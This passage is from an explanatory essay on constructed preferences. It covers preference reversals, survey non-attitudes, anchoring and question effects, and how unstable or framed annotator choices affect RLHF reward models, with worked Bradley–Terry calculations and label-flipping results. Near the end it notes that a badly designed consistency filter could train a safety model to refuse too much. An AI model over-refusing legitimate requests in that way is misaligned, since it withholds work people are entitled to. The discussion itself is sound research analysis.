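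If self-perception is right, preferences could also change when nobody has swapped anything. Johansson and colleagues imagine a person who slightly prefers A but happens to pick B, perhaps because their attention wandered. Seeing that they picked B, the person infers that they like it and is more likely to pick it again, so merely asking them to choose would have created a preference. The closest evidence comes from Taya and colleagues, whose participants rated the options they had really chosen further above the alternatives when they had explained the choice (0.91) than when they hadn't (0.68). Chen and Risen's objection doesn't apply here, because both figures come after a real choice and the computer assigned the pairs at random. As with the swapped faces, the effect of explaining was gone two weeks later.

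## How an ordinary question shapes the answer

In choice blindness experiments, researchers lie to people about what they answered. Claim 3 is that honest questions also shape their answers, and most of the evidence for it comes from older research on gambling, opinion polls and shopping. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews the part of this research he helped start and argues that people often construct their preferences as they answer, so a different question about the same options can produce a different preference.

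Slovic begins with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Likewise, people might read their preferences with some error, as they read body temperature, or simply know them, as they know the multiplication table. Or they might form them as they answer. Slovic thinks the research fits the third view best, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

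One way to test whether a question shapes its answer is to ask for the same preference by two different methods. Two stones rank the same by weight whether someone compares them on a balance or weighs them one at a time. Theories of rational choice assume that the order of a person's preferences likewise doesn't depend on how they are measured, a principle known as procedure invariance.

### Two bets that change places

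Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested the principle with pairs of bets. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, with the original points turned into dollars, the safe bet offered a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot offered an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average payoffs over many plays would be:

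Safe bet: 35/36 × $4 − 1/36 × $1 = $3.86

Long shot: 11/36 × $16 − 25/36 × $1.50 = $3.85

Participants first picked the bet they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but most people asked more for the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to choose between bets and to price them. When they choose, they can compare the bets feature by feature, and a near-certain win is an obvious attraction. When they set a price, they need an answer in dollars, so they start with the amount they could win and subtract something for the risk, but they don't subtract enough. To get from the prize to the average payoff, a seller has to subtract about $12 for the long shot but only 14 cents for the safe bet. Someone who subtracts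 three-quarters of each amount will ask about $6.90 for the long shot and $3.90 for the safe bet.

In the first experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices and set imaginary prices. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. If people had one preference and sometimes misreported it by accident, the two kinds of mismatch should have been about equally common, since the choices were almost evenly split. The students also rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 out of 4, whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so they weren't indifferent.

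Another, more careful experiment used real money. Each of 14 students chose and priced every bet three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round. A roulette wheel generated the offers for their tickets, so nobody could gain by exaggerating their prices. The students still reversed their preference 56% of the time when they had chosen the safe bet and 11% of the time when they had chosen the long shot.

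Afterwards, the experimenter interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. If gentler arguments failed, he showed them how their answers could make them lose money repeatedly. In the example above, the student buys the long shot for $6.90, swaps it for the safe bet she prefers, and sells that for $3.90. She is then $3 poorer, has no ticket, and can go through the same trades again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after hearing about these trades, but two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. One student said he used "two different models" for choosing and pricing, and wouldn't change his answers. These students were defending answers they had actually given, unlike the people in choice blindness experiments.

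### Economists try to get rid of the reversals

If people rank the same bets differently depending on the question, economists can't infer a single set of preferences from people's behavior. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. According to Slovic, they designed their experiments around 13 possible objections, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the original experimenters were psychologists. They let participants say they were indifferent, varied the incentives, and had economists run the study. Participants who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without incentives and 70% of the time with them.

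Slovic also describes a later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that identified where the contradiction arises. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3.90 and the long shot at $6.90. The experimenters then offer her a choice between the long shot and $5 in cash. If she takes the cash, she had priced the long shot above what it was worth to her when choosing. Such overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Only 10% came from circular choices, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The experiment established only that the two methods disagree, not that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it.

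If people overprice the long shot because both its prize and its price are in dollars, non-cash prizes should cause fewer reversals. When the experimenters replaced some of the money with prizes such as a week of free cinema or dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambles. In another study, 74% of participants preferred $1,600 in a year and a half to $2,500 in five years, yet 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

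Different amounts of random error don't seem to explain why choosing and pricing give different answers. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for preferences that vary by chance from one occasion to the next, and found that people were fairly regular within each task but seemed to think differently in the two. Asking the same question again would therefore make a researcher more certain of the answer without revealing that another question would have produced a different one.

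### Opinions that people may not have

A bet at least gives people something to evaluate, but a survey question may be about something they have never considered. The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

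People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. If people had simply changed their minds over time, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor, because there had been less time for change. Converse explained this pattern by supposing that some people had completely fixed opinions while everyone else answered at random. If 30 out of 100 people have fixed opinions and the other 70 toss coins, the 30 and about half of the 70 will take the same side twice. That makes 65 out of 100, which matches the observed 13 in 20.

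Converse found that this "black and white" model almost perfectly fitted one issue: the role of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other issues less well, and he allowed for a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

The model treats everyone whose answers vary as having no true attitude. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the same interviews and rejected the conclusion that only 20–30% of Americans held true attitudes. It argued that a person can have an attitude and still give somewhat different answers at different times. Other critics blamed vague questions. Converse partly answered this second objection by picking out people who had brought up an issue without prompting. Their answers to the same questions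 about it were far steadier, so even if the wording was poor, people who cared about the subject could cope with it.

### Answering with whatever comes to mind

Many people seem to have no fixed opinion, yet they don't seem to answer at random. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have reasons, or "considerations", for both sides of most issues. In their model, a question brings some of these considerations to mind, especially those the person has thought about recently, and the answer is roughly their average.

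In one example, a teacher emphatically favoured more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher may not have changed their mind about schools or the size of government, since a different reason could have come to mind each time.

A calculation shows how an earlier question can have the same effect. Suppose a woman has ten thoughts about whether the United States should admit communist reporters, four in favour and six against. She answers according to the majority of the first three that come to mind. If every set of three is equally likely, she has a one in three chance of saying yes.

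Now suppose the interviewer first asks whether Russia should admit American reporters. She says yes, and this reminds her that the same rule should apply to both countries, which was already one of her four reasons in favour. That reason is now certain to be among her three thoughts, so she will say yes to the communist reporters if at least one of the other two thoughts also favours them. The first question has raised her chance of saying yes from 33% to 58%, though it gave her no new reasons.

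In the Cold War survey on which this example draws, 37% of people said they would admit communist reporters when that question was asked alone, and 73% said so when the question about American reporters came first. The jump is larger than in the example, perhaps because people gave fairness more weight than other considerations once they had thought of it. Some may also have wanted to avoid looking inconsistent. The 37% isn't obviously the truer figure, because the earlier question may have reminded people of a principle they really held.

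Zaller and Feldman tested their model with a survey in which people answered policy questions and talked about what came to mind. Depending on the issue, 87% to 96% of people whose remarks all favoured the same side gave the same answer a month later, compared with 50% to 59% of the few whose remarks were evenly balanced. A weakness of these figures is that they come from the half of the sample that described their thoughts after answering, who may, as the stocking study suggested, have been inventing reasons for the answer they had already given. Among participants who talked before answering, remarks and answers were less closely correlated, at about 0.4 instead of 0.7 or more. Zaller and Feldman attribute most of the difference to errors in classifying the remarks, but invented reasons would also produce it.

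How one-sided a person sounded in one interview barely predicted whether they would answer the same way in the next. Like the teacher, many argued for one side in May and the other in June.

The order of questions doesn't affect everyone equally. Zaller and Feldman describe experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues in which an earlier question moved only people who said both that they had mixed feelings about an issue and that it mattered to them. The effect on this group averaged 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that the way a question presented an issue changed the level of support in two of the four policy areas he tested.

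If the model is right, the variation in someone's answers reflects their mix of reasons. A person with eight reasons for a policy and two against, who answers with the first that comes to mind, will support it 80% of the time. A single answer can't reveal that mix, but many answers on different occasions could, provided the interviewer doesn't keep bringing up the same reason.

### Prices that start from a random number

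In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tried to influence people with irrelevant numbers. They showed business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment. According to their summary in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they asked whether each student would buy a product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of the student's social security number, an essentially random identification number. The students then stated the most they would pay.

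The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. The first price depends partly on an arbitrary number, known as an anchor, and later prices stay in sensible proportion to the first. Someone who saw only one student's prices would see orderly preferences and no sign that a different number would have shifted all the prices.

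Other researchers have usually found weaker effects. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for things. The anchoring effect was moderate overall and smaller than in the early studies. Paying participants according to their answers made no clear difference. Anchors that weren't random had stronger effects, as one would expect if people sometimes treat a suggested price as a clue to what something is worth. The threefold difference in offers for the keyboard is therefore not typical.

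*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) also noted that anchors reliably affect estimates of facts, but that studies of willingness to pay had found inconsistent effects. In one large experiment, sellers could see that the suggested price for a bottle of wine was random, and it had no detectable effect on the price they wanted. So anchors can influence stated prices, but the effect varies a good deal between settings.

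### When a question changes what people do

Asking people about their future behaviour can also change it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, Sherman (1980) asked people whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if someone requested it. About 48% said they would. When a caller made the request a few days later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. The predictions were too optimistic, but making them seems to have brought people's behaviour closer to what they predicted.

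This is a problem for anyone who checks stated preferences against later behaviour. If a man says he will volunteer and then does, his answer looks like an accurate report of an intention he already had. Without a comparison group that wasn't asked, nobody can tell how much of his behaviour the question caused.

Sherman's result was unusually large. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have done something without being asked, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60%. The effect was larger for easy and socially desirable behaviour, and among students. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main explanations.

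Even 0.24 may be too high. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016) reported 0.14 in another analysis, with smaller effects in the better-controlled studies. Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) analysed only randomised trials on health-related behaviour and found 0.09, which would raise a 50% rate to about 54%. They also found signs of publication bias (studies with positive results being more likely to appear in print) and warned that the true effect could be smaller still. A single question probably changes what some people do, but usually not by much.

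### The case for preferences that people discover

Plott, who had tried and failed with Grether to get rid of preference reversals, later proposed an explanation for them that kept the idea of stable preferences. According to his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people have consistent underlying preferences but may not know how to act on them in an unfamiliar situation. Their first answers are impulsive and full of mistakes, including reversals. As they practise, see the consequences and have a reason to care, their answers come to reflect what they wanted all along.

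The hypothesis predicts that reversals will fade with experience, and in some experiments they do. Slovic reports that two teams (Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether) eliminated them in markets where participants traded repeatedly, saw the results and were heavily penalized for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether varied incentives, repetition and feedback in both market and non-market settings. Money alone doesn't seem to reduce reversals, since Grether and Plott had found more of them when they paid participants than when they didn't.

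Consistency after practice is weaker evidence for Plott's view than it may seem. The student who kept losing $3 could stop the losses by asking less for the long shot, or by keeping her price and choosing the long shot over the safe bet. Either change would make her answers consistent, but the two would leave her with opposite preferences. She would learn to avoid contradictions by losing money on them, but the losses may not affect which change she makes. The evidence would support Plott's view only if people who started with different questions ended up with the same preference.

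Ariely and colleagues concluded that the influence of an arbitrary starting price does not shrink as people gain experience with a product, and that markets don't necessarily reduce it. Later studies found weaker results, which makes it harder to know how general this is. But Ariely's experiments show that orderly answers can follow from an arbitrary first one, so orderly answers alone don't prove that a preference existed before the question.

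Party allegiance is better evidence for preferences that last. Converse found that people's attachment to a political party was far more stable between 1958 and 1960 than their answers on any policy question. He thought this ironic, because in theory people support a party to get the policies they want. In *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, Sears and Funk (1999) followed a group of Americans from 1940 to 1977 and found that their party loyalties remained highly stable. Researchers had originally selected them as gifted children, so they weren't typical voters. A single interview did not create loyalties that lasted for decades. The Argentine voters who accepted false policy answers but kept their candidate may have been relying on something similar.

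Zaller later acknowledged that his theory was incomplete, and in a 2012 essay he described some attitudes as less conventional and "harder-to-shape" than those his model explains. Even stable loyalties don't determine how people will answer a new question about tax or foreign aid. Whether any preference would stay the same however people were asked about it is a separate question.

### Where construction is strongest

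The evidence on both sides fits together fairly well if how much people construct their preferences depends on the situation. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning knows what it tastes like, compares it mainly with other coffee, and finds out at once when a new one is worse. She has little to work out when asked about coffee. Construction should be strongest when the options are unfamiliar, the choice involves trade-offs between unlike goods, and people get no feedback.

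Plott and Slovic agree that a question can shape the answer when the subject is unfamiliar, although they disagree about what lies behind people's first answers. Familiarity also helps to explain why Converse's respondents gave steadier answers on issues they had raised themselves. But it doesn't guarantee steady answers. In Tourangeau's experiments, question order often influenced people's answers even on issues they considered important. Having thought about a subject may not help much if the thoughts conflict.

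Trade-offs between unlike goods are difficult because people have no common unit for them. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more. When participants had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing, such as the cost of the more expensive programme, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic argues that people making a choice look for a good reason for it, and saving lives is an excellent one, whereas people filling in a number have to work out an exchange rate between lives and money.

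Irwin and colleagues found a similar conflict when they asked people about cleaner air and a better computer. People tended to choose cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of participants contradicted themselves in this way. This may be because people are used to seeing prices for computers, while few have ever bought cleaner air.

Feedback gives people a chance to notice that an answer was wrong for them, but someone asked in a survey what they would pay to protect a wetland is unlikely to find out whether the price they stated was too high. They have also probably never bought a wetland, and they have to weigh wildlife against money. Slovic describes valuing environmental changes as a complex, unfamiliar task, for which he would not expect people to have stable preferences. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the designers of such surveys should work as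 architects, "not as archaeologists", and openly help people build a defensible value one component at a time. People who compare chatbot replies may face the same difficulties, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to construct their preferences most often when the replies are ambiguous or raise questions of value.

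## What happens when such answers train a reward model

The data for training a reward model usually record which of two replies an annotator picked, but not how firmly the annotator preferred it or whether a different question would have changed the pick. The damage from unstable answers depends on how developers turn picks into scores.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two replies' scores (r) into the probability that an annotator picks one over the other. Training works backwards from the picks to the scores. Developers adjust the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, they try to reduce a quantity called the loss:

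loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

If the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the rejected one, it gives that choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen reply 2 points below, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

Suppose that many annotators compare the same two replies and 80% pick A. The average loss is lowest when the model also gives A an 80% chance, which requires a gap of

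log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

The odds of picking A are 0.8/0.2, and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. Ideally, the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the vote. But developers often collect only one vote per pair, so the model has to generalise from similar pairs.

The loss can also handle ties. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which an annotator with no preference counts as half a vote for each reply, which pulls the two scores together. If that annotator has to pick one anyway, the choice counts as a whole vote for that reply.

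### A choice blindness test with annotators

Wu ran the first choice blindness experiment on the annotation task. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. After ten of the comparisons, Wu showed participants a single reply on a new page, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. In four of these ten cases, it was the reply they had rejected.

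Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. In one swapped trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

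Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) drew on the content of the reply on the screen, while 69 (34.5%) drew on the reply the participant had actually chosen. Another 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Some participants seem to have noticed the swaps without saying so at the time, as in the experiments with photographs. Nine who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

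Language models coded the justifications. Deciding whether a participant had objected was fairly easy, and two models agreed every time. But they counted an objection only if the participant said outright that the reply on the screen was not the one they had selected, so someone who only criticised it counted as having missed the swap. Sorting the justifications by content takes more judgement. Wu checked the first round by hand, and a second round of models then moved 13 justifications to other categories. Wu accepts that having people check a sample would make the results more reliable.

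Wu concludes that annotators who let a swap pass produce a corrupted training signal, whether they noticed it or not. This doesn't follow, because in ordinary annotation the platform stores the original click and nobody swaps it afterwards. The participant in the morning-star example had already cast a valid vote for the reply about Venus. The unreported swaps show that annotators can easily lose track of a choice they made moments earlier, or give it up, but not that the choice was arbitrary or the label is false.

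The result does matter when software records the wrong choice. Wu mentions a bug in the scores of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the top-ranked reply in nearly half of the examples, and nobody found the bug until someone inspected the data by hand months after the release. If annotators accept 91% of swapped choices, a developer can't rely on them to catch such errors by reviewing their own records.

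In the experiment, participants' original choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time; coin tosses would have matched 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. Many of the labels would therefore have been different if another person had chosen them. This doesn't prove that anyone lacked a preference, because two people can hold firm but different views.

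### Why random errors shrink the scores but keep the order

To find out how much false labels matter, Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after randomly flipping 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. One model had 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the other had 2 billion. Wu then tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels, using two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the annotator's preferred reply higher. The reward margin is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's score, averaged over all pairs.

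The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were false for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy barely changed at first. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently than after training on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

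A short calculation explains why the two measures come apart. Let p be the share of annotators who would pick A, and let a share s of all labels flip at random. A label in favour of A is now either a vote for A that didn't flip or a vote for B that did:

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If 80% of annotators prefer A and 30% of labels flip, A's share becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49, so the gap between the scores shrinks by almost two-thirds. But A is still ahead. Rearranging the formula shows that this always happens when fewer than half of the labels flip:

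p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

Random flips pull the vote on each pair of replies towards 50%, but not past it. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so it can stay almost the same even when the margin between the replies shrinks sharply.

According to the formula, the gap should halve when about 25% of labels flip if annotators are almost evenly split, and when about 15% flip if they are split 95 to 5. The smaller model's 16.3% is within this range, but the larger model's 32.6% is above it. The formula assumes that a model matches the labels' log-odds exactly, which a real model trained once on noisy data won't do. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more false labels, but comparing two quite different models can't establish this.

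Accuracy falls because a small lead is easy to miss when the number of votes is limited. If 30% of labels flip, a 55–45 split becomes 52–48. A developer would then need about six times as many votes to identify the leading reply with the same confidence, because the number required grows with 1/(1 − 2s)², where s is the share of labels flipped. Random errors therefore act much like a loss of data, which a company with millions of comparisons may be able to tolerate but a small team may not.

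A halved margin is less alarming than it sounds. If every score shrinks by half, the replies keep the same ranking, and developers can scale the scores back up. A more practical test is whether the model still helps to select good replies. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies, took the one that a given reward model scored highest, and scored it again with the model trained on the original labels. The advantage over a random pick shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. The formula predicts this last result, since p′ is then 0.5 whatever people preferred. (The test measures agreement with the model trained on the original labels, not whether people would like the selected replies.)

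Even the reward model trained on 50% flipped labels scored its top replies higher as the number of candidates grew. We would expect this from any set of scores, even meaningless ones, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore see apparent progress even when the replies haven't improved.

### Errors in the closest comparisons

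Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, either for the pairs with the smallest margins or for those with the largest. Flipping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips. This could be worrying, because people are more likely to accept a false answer when their preference is weak.

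The formula doesn't explain this result and, if anything, predicts the opposite. Turning a 95–5 vote into 5–95 is a much larger error than turning 55–45 into 45–55. Wu argues that close comparisons contribute more than their share to what a reward model learns, which is true when the labels are correct. A comparison changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the rejected reply. This probability is 50% for a tie, but only 12% for a pair whose scores are already 2 points apart in the right direction. If that clear pair's label is flipped, the probability rises to 88%. Clear pairs with false labels should therefore do a lot of damage, so the experiment is worth repeating with other models and data before relying on it.

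The experiment also corrupted the labels more than real annotation would. It reversed every label in the closest group, whereas people who can't tell two replies apart will pick the better one about half the time. Their votes would carry no information about which reply is better, but they wouldn't consistently favor the worse one.

### When a question pushes everyone the same way

The framing of a question can reverse the result of a close comparison. Suppose that 55% of annotators would pick A when asked a neutral question, but the wording of the actual question favours B and lowers everyone's log-odds of picking A by 0.4. Now only 45% pick A, and the reward model learns that B is better. Collecting more votes makes a majority for B more likely, and with 1,001 annotators the probability is more than 99.9%. A comparison that A would have won with 80% of the vote would not be reversed, because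 A would still get 73%.

A shared frame therefore does the most harm in close comparisons, where people may also be especially likely to construct their preferences. Developers can cancel some frames by varying them at random, as they can with the order of the replies. But the annotators on a project usually all answer the same question on the same screen.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far training and the interface can change annotators' answers. Participants compared pairs of short paths that a vehicle took through a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin, and earned 50 points for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone these rules and so knew what participants were supposed to value.

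An annotator could reasonably compare such paths by the points earned along each one, or by how good the driver's decisions were, given where they lead. A path that picks up a coin while moving away from the destination may earn more points but involve worse decisions. Developers who train a reward model have to assume one standard or the other.

In the first experiment, some participants saw each path's points, and others saw a number for how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but in both groups, of about 40 people each, choices moved towards the standard they were shown. In the second experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught participants to apply one of the standards, and their choices also moved towards it. When participants then judged a new game, only those trained to add up points still differed significantly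 from the control group. The researchers suspect that the other standard took too much effort.

The third experiment changed only the question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?" and nine others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second group's choices fitted the points standard slightly better than the first group's, a statistically significant difference. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage a third standard significantly shifted people towards the decision standard instead. Wording can therefore matter, but its effects were small and hard to predict, and the groups were very small.

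These results don't show that the participants lacked stable preferences. The rules of the game fixed what counted as success, and the researchers tried to change only how people turned those rules into an answer. A question about immediate outcomes also differs from a question about preference, so it may deserve a different answer. Developers still have a problem, because they would put both sets of answers into the same formula and get different scores.

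Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity. If a learning algorithm assumes a particular standard, its developers can train annotators in that standard or choose a question that fits it. The resulting reward models often produced better driving, but training people to add up points made the results worse. Since developers can't entirely avoid influencing annotators, choosing the influence deliberately and testing it seems better than leaving it to chance. But the scores then partly reflect what the developers decided annotators should pay attention to.

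### Testing whether annotators are consistent

A single vote can't reveal whether it came from a firm preference, a frame or a careless click. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response that developers should treat differently:

- A non-attitude contains no information about what the annotator values, so developers should drop it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference contains some information, but may not hold in other contexts. Developers should improve the question and interpret the answer with caution.
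- A measurement artifact results from a failure of the task, for example when an annotator misreads a reply. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference is suitable for training, even when people disagree.

The boundaries are blurred, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range from no signal to a strong one. They propose four tests to find out where an answer belongs:

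| Test | What the annotator judges | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | The same item on two occasions | A non-attitude |
| Framing | The same content in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | The same two replies in the opposite order | Careless answering |
| Across items | Several items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or one that is still forming |

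The first test can measure random error. If annotators have a settled choice but slip at random in a share s of their answers, they will give the same answer twice with probability (1 − s)² + s², which is 82% when s is 0.1 and 58% when s is 0.3. Developers have to change the wording or the order to detect a framing effect that is present both times. None of the tests will detect that two annotators consistently use "helpful" differently, one to mean informative and the other to mean emotionally supportive.

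Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that testing by repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Few existing datasets include such repeats, so the researchers searched two that contain identical or similar items.

In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases where a person rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each kind is, because the sample contained only inconsistent answers. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content,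 so inconsistent ratings of greetings were likely to be classified as non-attitudes. A reply may also deserve different ratings in different conversations.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown.

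Two of these pairs show the difference between random errors and a shared frame. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor requests, 24% gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding more annotators would not remove that gap. It may not be an error, though, since ignoring alarms could seem more reckless to people.

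### What a consistency filter removes

If inconsistent annotators add mostly noise, removing them should improve the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with the harm ratings and report that it reversed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the requests, which seems to overstate the filter's effect. In their detailed results, which simulate panels of five annotators, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests with only the more consistent half of the annotators and on 11 with only the less consistent half. Together these make 28 requests (18.7%), but only the 17 (about 11%) resulted from removing inconsistent annotators.

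Li, Mire and their co-authors had also deliberately chosen borderline requests, on which people were likely to disagree. Many verdicts on such requests depend on a few votes, so almost any change of annotators would reverse some of them. The share would probably be much smaller in a dataset with more clear-cut cases.

A more serious problem is that the filter defines inconsistency by comparing a person's ratings of different requests, not repeated ones. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

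But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose each theme contains some mild requests and some severe ones. One annotator judges each request by its severity, giving 20 to the mild ones and 90 to the severe ones. Her ratings vary as much within each theme as overall, so her ratio is about 1. Another annotator judges only by theme, giving 90 to everything about self-harm and 20 to everything about finance, so his ratio is 0. Both might repeat their ratings exactly a month later, yet the filter would remove only her.

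This could also explain why the consistent half rated requests 13 points higher on average. Someone who gives a high rating to anything that touches on a dangerous subject will seem both strict and consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency, but some of the raters they classed as inconsistent may have been making exceptions for harmless requests. If so, a safety model trained on the filtered ratings would learn to refuse too much.

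Even with a better measure, filtering could remove people whose views matter. Li and colleagues found that disagreement about harm is partly systematic. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, although personal traits explained only a small part of the variation. Dropping the more lenient annotators may therefore exclude a genuine point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues found no personal trait that reliably predicted inconsistency, so their filter probably doesn't target a particular social group. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting answers this way produces a better reward model.

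It may often be better to keep the varied answers and collect more of them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this preference as a reward gap of about 1.1 between the two options, but developers have to ask in several contexts to learn that gap.

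### AI judges as a substitute

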